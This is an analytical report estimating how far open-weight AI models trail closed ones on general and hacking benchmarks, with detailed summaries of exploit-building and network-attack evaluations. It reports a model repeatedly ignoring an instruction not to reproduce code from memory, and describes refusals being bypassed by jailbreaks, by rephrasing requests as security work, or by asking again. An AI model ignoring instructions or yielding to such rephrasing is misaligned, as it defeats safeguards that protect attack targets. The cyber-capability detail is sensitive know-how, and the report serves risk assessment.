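The same difference in ability can produce a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one. Choosing easy tests can therefore make open models look close to the frontier, even if every score is reported accurately. CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek and 96% for GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but 46% and 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

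A single number per model also can't show that models are better at some tasks than others. CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index in a similar way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics, which gives each score a margin of uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

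The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is simpler. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as an average of four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index doesn't adjust for difficulty, so scores can fall sharply when the company introduces harder tests. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in April 2026, but it scores 4 on the later version of the index used in *Gemma 4 31B*, a page that Artificial Analysis keeps updating. The model didn't get worse, so comparing scores across versions of the index is meaningless.

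### Calculating a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

GLM-4.7 led the open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at the start of 2026. In April, the company listed it and Gemma 4 31B on the same version of the index. The company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives the closed models' scores for comparison. It lists GPT-5 at two settings, which control how long the model reasons before answering.

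| Open model | Score | D | Closed model with that score | T | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | December 22, 2025 | GPT-5 (medium) | August 7, 2025 | 137 days |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | April 2, 2026 | GPT-5 (low) | August 7, 2025 | 238 days |

The large model trails by four and a half months and the small one by nearly eight. Both gaps are minimums, since another closed model may have reached 39 or 42 before GPT-5 did.

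The lag also keeps growing until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model that first reached the same score, when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag of open models as a group had grown to 93 days. Researchers who measure only on release days will therefore get shorter lags than those who average over every day.

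### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the gap for the year so far at four months, or 8 points.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can easily pass.

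Six months seems a fairer summary of Epoch AI's data than four. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher. As a rough check, Epoch reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind closed models. It judged the model similar to GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Using the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 2.2 months, which was consistent with DeepSeek's results and was the smallest on record at the time.

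CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice what Epoch found that same spring, but this doesn't show that the gap is widening. The two numbers come from different tests, and CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones instead of closed with open. CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter gap. The leading open model of June 2026 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

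Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to match closed ones halves with each era of language models. They define three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each, mostly on tests they ran themselves. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview in the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

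Three eras are little evidence for a rule that the gap halves each time, and the last halving depends on measuring from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at about the same time, did better on the tests. Open models took six months to match it, which is shorter than the earlier gap of 8.5 months but not half of it.

Several more estimates came out in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate for open models. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete at least half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7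 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months on hacking.

| Published | Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
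| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 by December 3 |

I can't find a clear trend in these figures. The best evidence is Raschka's, which scores every model since May 2024 on one fixed index. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1, 2026. The lag has moved up and down between two and six months for more than two years, while the models have improved a great deal.

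### Why the estimates differ

The most important reason is probably that developers can prepare for public tests. Once benchmark questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. This is called contamination. Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar questions, which gives it a real skill, but a narrower one than its score suggests.

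In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private. These estimates are based on about 110 crossings of score thresholds, which were usually set every five percentage points on each benchmark. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

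Factors other than contamination could also explain that difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models might just be worse at reasoning. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some of the private tests also weren't entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which could have helped closed models.

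CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 deals with some of these objections. It ran the weights on rented cloud hardware that it set up itself, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to make sure that the setup worked. It also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of its tests concern software engineering, one public and one that CAISI wrote and kept to itself:

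| Software test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 34 on the private one. Part of the difference arises because all the models do well on the public test, which leaves less room for a gap. Comparing odds adjusts for this. If the scores are treated as chances of success, GPT-5.5's odds are 1.5 times DeepSeek's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one, so the private gap is still much wider. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

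Private tests are usually the better guide to danger, because an attacker's model on a real company's network will face things it hasn't seen before. But a model that does well only on familiar material can still be enough for some kinds of misuse, such as exploiting a well-known flaw on a server that nobody has updated.

The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, depend heavily on who picked the tests. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues report that it may score higher than Fable 5 on their own composite, which would mean no lag, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind.

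Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single number hides this kind of unevenness. The industry's focus moves to new tasks every 12 to 18 months. The leading American laboratories pay very large sums for environments where models can practise those tasks, and other laboratories, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Open models then catch up on the tasks that popular benchmarks cover, while closed models have begun moving into fields like law, accounting and healthcare, where there are few good tests. Lambert suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, but considers it naive to attribute their success to that and calls their systems "genuinely strong models".

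Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. It can shorten the lag considerably, but the copy will tend to be best at whatever the collected answers covered. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the leading American models at developing software exploits. Lambert thinks people overrate distillation compared with the trade in practice environments. An open model's general score may still overstate what it can do in a field where closed models refuse to answer, because there would be fewer answers to copy.

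**Unreleased models.** All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Claude Fable 5, they calculate a delay of 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding such a delay would more than double many of the lags above, but open developers also need some time between training and release, so the true difference is smaller. The delay doesn't affect how long paying customers have a capability before it appears in a downloadable model, but it does give a closed developer extra months to warn others about what is coming.

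Some reports measure the gap in points instead of time, which can give a very different result. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's figures from July 2026, in which closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 after DeepSeek-R1 came out, and by 3.3 points in mid-2026. Yet in Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at release. An open model can be months behind closed models and still score nearly as well if they have hardly improved in that time.

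When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind but many points lower. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 was at 60. The time gap is the right measure for estimating when a dangerous ability will become downloadable. The score gap matters more when an attacker with an open model faces a defender with the best closed one.

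### Gemma-class models: roughly a year behind

Almost everything above concerns models that need a rack of expensive hardware. The most relevant study for Gemma is from August 2025, when Epoch AI examined how far models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the frontier.

Epoch first worked out how large a model fits in a graphics card's memory, which has to hold the weights, the working memory that grows with the conversation, and some overhead. Compressed to four bits, a model takes up about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters need about 20 gibibytes. Epoch added 6.6 gibibytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 2 for overhead. The total just fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 29.8 gibibytes and cost under $2,500. The older RTX 4090 could hold at most about 28 billion parameters.

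Epoch then drew one trend line through the best small models at each date and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average time gap between them. Small models were 6 to 12 months behind, depending on the test. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

The finding holds up reasonably well for models from early 2026. The table applies the lag formula to Gemma 4 31B. Epoch lists that model without a score, so for Epoch's index the table uses a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters instead.

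| Test | Average lag in Epoch's 2025 study | Small model in 2026 | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | Gemma 4 31B, 39 | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | At least 7.8 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | Gemma 4 31B, 86% | Grok 4, 87%, July 2025 | 8.8 months |
| Arena votes | 12.4 months | Gemma 4 31B, 1451 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1458, March 2025 | 12.3 months |
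| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not included | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 144.9 | o3, 147.3, April 2025 | 10.3 months |

These lags are for single models, whereas the 2025 figures are distances between trend lines, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. The Arena comparison is especially rough because the two ratings are from different dates and the site's ratings shift as new models join. The GPQA scores come from two different evaluators. Still, the lag is between eight months and just over a year on four different tests.

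Gemma-class models were also surprisingly close to much larger open ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, which had been among the best open models the previous December. Its headline that small models now offered "GPT-5 level intelligence" was slightly overstated, because they matched GPT-5 only at its low and medium settings.

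The other Gemma models scored much lower. Artificial Analysis put the 26B-A4B model at 31, E4B at 19, E2B at 15 and the older Gemma 3 27B at 10. Gemma 4 31B trailed Qwen3.5 27B by three points, mainly because it was worse at agentic tasks, a category that includes attacking a network.

Small models look much weaker on harder tests. Artificial Analysis now gives Gemma 4 31B a score of 4 on an index where the median open model with 4 to 40 billion parameters scores 11. Mozilla's September report put the best open model that runs on one GPU at 40, 23 points below the top score. The best one that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top. A data-centre GPU can hold a much bigger model than a gaming card, so the gap may well be larger than 23 points for models run at home.

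By December 2026, nearly 16 months had passed since GPT-5 came out, and Google hadn't published a general Gemma model stronger than Gemma 4. Newer small models from other companies have overtaken it, as the median of the 11 models shows, so Gemma-class models as a group lag by less time than Gemma 4 does.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public tests. For large models, the measured lag was about five months on public tests and nine on private ones. If the lag grew as much for small models, Gemma-class models would be about a year and a half behind. This is only an extrapolation, but I take it more seriously than the six-month figure at the low end of Epoch's range.

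OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. If small models continue to lag by eight months to a year and a half, a model that runs on a gaming card will match Astra's general benchmark scores roughly between mid-2027 and early 2028. This forecast might be too early, because a lag can only be measured once an open model has caught up, and the gaps that are still open could turn out to be longer. It also assumes that a small model with Astra's general scores would be as good at hacking, which general benchmarks can't establish.

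## Outside tests of open models' hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test than weapons work, because evaluators can let a model attack an isolated copy of a real system and see whether it gets in. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, do much of this testing for open models. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, Anthropic, Japan's AI safety institute and the security company Irregular also published results.

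Almost all of these tests cover the leading open models, and very few hacking scores exist for Gemma-sized ones. The leading models improved a great deal within a few months. The best open model of June 2026 stalled a third of the way through a simulated break-in at a company. By October, its successor had built working exploits for the then-current version of Firefox. (An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner doesn't want.)

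### What the tests involve

The simplest tests are short, self-contained problems, such as finding the flaw in a small program. AISI has 96 of them and uses 70 to compare new models with old ones. It sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need to solve them: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. These problems show which skills a model has, but unlike a real attacker, the model is given a target that is known to have a solution.

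Exploit-building benchmarks test a single skill in more depth. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. It is graded on 16 milestones, which range from little more than crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, so a model can score 30% without completing an exploit.

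ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw or get a victim to open the malicious page. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, the benchmark's developers also found that models used the intended flaw for only 36% to 83% of the milestones they reached, depending on the model, and other bugs for the rest. An attacker wouldn't care which bug worked, but this makes the score a poor measure of how well a model can exploit a particular flaw.

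Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Unlike short tasks, ranges test whether a model can keep to a plan and recover from mistakes.

The main thing missing from the ranges is a defender. Nobody watches the network, there are no defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The builders also include a working attack route, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. In a real company, the security team might notice the first clumsy step and lock the intruder out. The short tasks and ExploitBench have no defender either, but the omission matters more for ranges because people are more likely to read a completed range as a successful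 attack.

### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

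The open models were further behind on "The Last Ones", where AISI averaged ten runs per model and allowed 100 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

From these results, AISI put the lag of leading open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months, because on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. The narrowing since 2025 depends a good deal on one model, GLM-5.2.

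Other evaluators got similar figures. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks to measure the length of hacking tasks that models can complete half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. The length of those tasks has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones can.

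For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, the published estimates seem to disagree. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an official US estimate of about four months. Barry's figure of six to seven months comes from a version of Epoch AI's index built only from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate:

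| Model | Released | Score on Epoch AI's cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October 2026 | 171 |

Much of the disagreement is about which end date to use when measuring the lag. Epoch AI measured from the closed models of March and April to October, when it published. The lag formula in the previous section ends instead at the release of GLM-5.3's weights, at about the end of August. By that measure, the first closed models to score at least 160 came out four to five months earlier, which is close to the official estimate. Epoch AI warns that some models' scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of a month means little.

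Being a few months behind doesn't mean paying more. AISI compared costs at the prices that developers advertise:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| A range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| A range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
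| A short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

AISI rented the open models from other providers, so its real costs may have been different. Still, one Opus run on the range costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra attempts help an attacker whose model fails by chance, but not one whose model gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

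### Building exploits

The leading open models of early summer 2026 were poor at building exploits. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives these scores, in which CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

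GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview swap places between the two tests, so even among closed models there isn't a single ranking for hacking.

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which was then about to become the largest leading open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the most capable American models. The Decoder reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the American models. CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points can come from the set-up. The gap was widest at the top milestone, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the American models achieved on an average of 20.

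GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within weeks. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within a two-hour limit, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai built both on the same base model, and the whole gain came from further training on more tasks and in more practice environments.

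Outsiders have largely confirmed the developer's own scores for GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 also took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

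Z.ai and Anthropic both had a reason to report a high figure. Z.ai profits from a reputation for capable models, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. On October 30, Japan's AI safety institute, which had no such stake, also reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

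Mythos Preview dates from April and was behind the frontier by July, when the best American models were completing exploits for about half of the flaws in ExploitBench. But Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview risky enough to give it only to selected defenders at first. Less than five months later, people could download a model with similar exploit-building skill, so defenders had about that much warning.

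### Turning security fixes into exploits

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a task closer to what criminals do. When the developers of an open-source program fix a security flaw, the fix often appears in their public code days or weeks before users receive the update. In the meantime, anyone can study the fix to work out what the flaw was. This used to take rare expertise, which limited how many people could exploit the delay.

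Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could develop Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click a link. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26, and that the model took 12 to 48 hours each time.

GLM-5.3's six out of six is less impressive than it sounds, because the successes weren't independent. Each also relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could still succeed without that flaw. The model failed on Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent around $100,000.

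The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash cost even less to use. Anthropic's researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's failure on Chrome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts Flash at 320 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest Gemma.

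Closed models could do similar things earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The Firefox results aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while the model in Epoch AI's test could choose whichever fix looked most promising in each release.

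GLM-5.3 seems to meet OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, given what it did to a browser that ordinary people were using. So at least one downloadable model probably fails under an absolute standard.

### Attacking a whole network

The evidence of hacking ability is weaker for long attacks. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

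Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often that would happen, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts, so they were more reliable.

Reliability matters less on a range than on a real network, because evaluators reset the range after each failure, while failed attacks on a company can alert it. With those resets, a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A real attacker can instead try ten different companies once each, which works well for a criminal who doesn't mind which company pays but badly for someone after a particular target.

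Irregular tests models on its own range-style benchmark, with scenarios based on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, the model coordinated actions across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

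Closed models did far better. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios. The tests were separate and used different scenarios, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it can't be due to chance. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

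GLM-5.3 therefore seems nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits but far behind the leading closed models at running an entire attack. Z.ai's training probably explains part of this difference. Developers can easily automate checks of whether an exploit works, so they can let a model practise on thousands of examples. AISI also found a wider gap for GLM-5.2 on ranges than on short tasks, although it considers its range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

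### What the models refuse

CAISI also wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as building an attack program or evading security software, to test whether GLM-5.2 would refuse them. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If anything, the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

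But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. A test made up of openly criminal requests can make a model look much safer than it is, because an attacker can get equally useful help by describing the same job as ordinary security work. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 didn't refuse offensive tasks in their tests either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again.

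CAISI ran a similar test for biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often reduced the detail of its answers. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public can't switch these off, so the better closed model may block hacking work for someone with an ordinary account. For that person, GLM-5.3 could be the most useful hacking model available, even though it trails the frontier by months.

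### Reasons to think the scores are too low

AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and says it probably underestimates their ability slightly. CAISI used a standard agent program and left the models' trained refusals in place. Real attackers can write better tools, remove the refusals and spend more.

In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Tests with a fixed token budget therefore underestimate what a patient, well-funded attacker could do, perhaps by more than "slightly".

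Open models' lag behind closed models depends less on the test setup than their scores do. When AISI repeated its comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original budget per attempt, each open model still matched the same closed models. A larger budget apparently helps open and closed models about equally. A test with a small budget can still understate an open model's absolute ability.

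### Reasons to think the threat is smaller

The most common objection to these tests is that the targets are too easy. This is a good objection to the ranges, for the reasons given above, but it is less persuasive for Epoch AI's Firefox test, which targeted real software that Mozilla's engineers work hard to protect. The attacks on Chrome failed, which suggests that the best-defended software is still beyond open models. But most of the software that companies run is less well defended than Chrome.

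Models can also do better on these tests by remembering the original code. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking it to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs reviewed, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. In some of those runs, it had already found the flaw and used its memory only as support. In another test, the researchers explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway. The model will probably do worse on a company's private software.

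ExploitBench could have a similar problem, because all the flaws it tests are public and some are years old. Epoch AI's Firefox test best addresses this worry, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights before the relevant fixes existed, so the model can't have learnt them in training.

Attack scores also don't measure what defenders gain. Z.ai reports that its systems found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which can now be fixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement over how much such systems help defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers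 adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

The Firefox test gives some support to both. Epoch AI's work led Mozilla to fix a vulnerability, but it showed that users can remain exposed until an update reaches them. Releasing updates faster would shorten that exposure, whichever side has the better model.

### What this means for Gemma-class models

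Gemma 4 31B appears to have no published scores on AISI's tasks, ExploitBench, "The Last Ones" or Cybench, an older and easier set of capture-the-flag challenges. The nearest substitute is a table CAISI published in December 2025, which includes OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. CVE-Bench, in the last column, tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
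|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss (open) | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 16.7% | 26.7% |

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the table doesn't show which one CAISI used. Only the smaller one is Gemma-class. But even the larger one is about an eighth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, and gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi on Cybench, though lower on CVE-Bench. Evidently, a model can compete with a much larger one on short hacking tasks.

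Gemma 4 31B would probably solve around 40% to 50% of Cybench, a rough guess based on its position on general benchmarks. On those, it was slightly below DeepSeek V3.2, whose predecessor, V3.1, solved 40% of Cybench. It was also roughly level with GPT-5 at its lowest setting. GPT-5 solved 73.5% in CAISI's test, presumably with more time to reason. A score of 40% to 50% would make Gemma a real help to a beginner practising on known kinds of flaws. Its score could be lower, because it is weaker at agentic work than you would expect from its overall index score.

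On the harder tests, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of "The Last Ones" and completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Gemma 4 31B is much smaller and less capable, so it would very probably do worse on both. As downloaded, Gemma is unlikely to break into a company network or build an exploit for a modern browser.

The qualification "as downloaded" matters because extra training can improve a model's hacking ability. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's exploit-building score this way without changing the base model, so a model's general scores are a weak guide to how good it can become at hacking. Someone could give a Gemma-class model the same kind of training. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that specialise in finding vulnerabilities, for defenders to use. A small model has less room to improve than GLM did, but nobody has published a test of how much it could improve.

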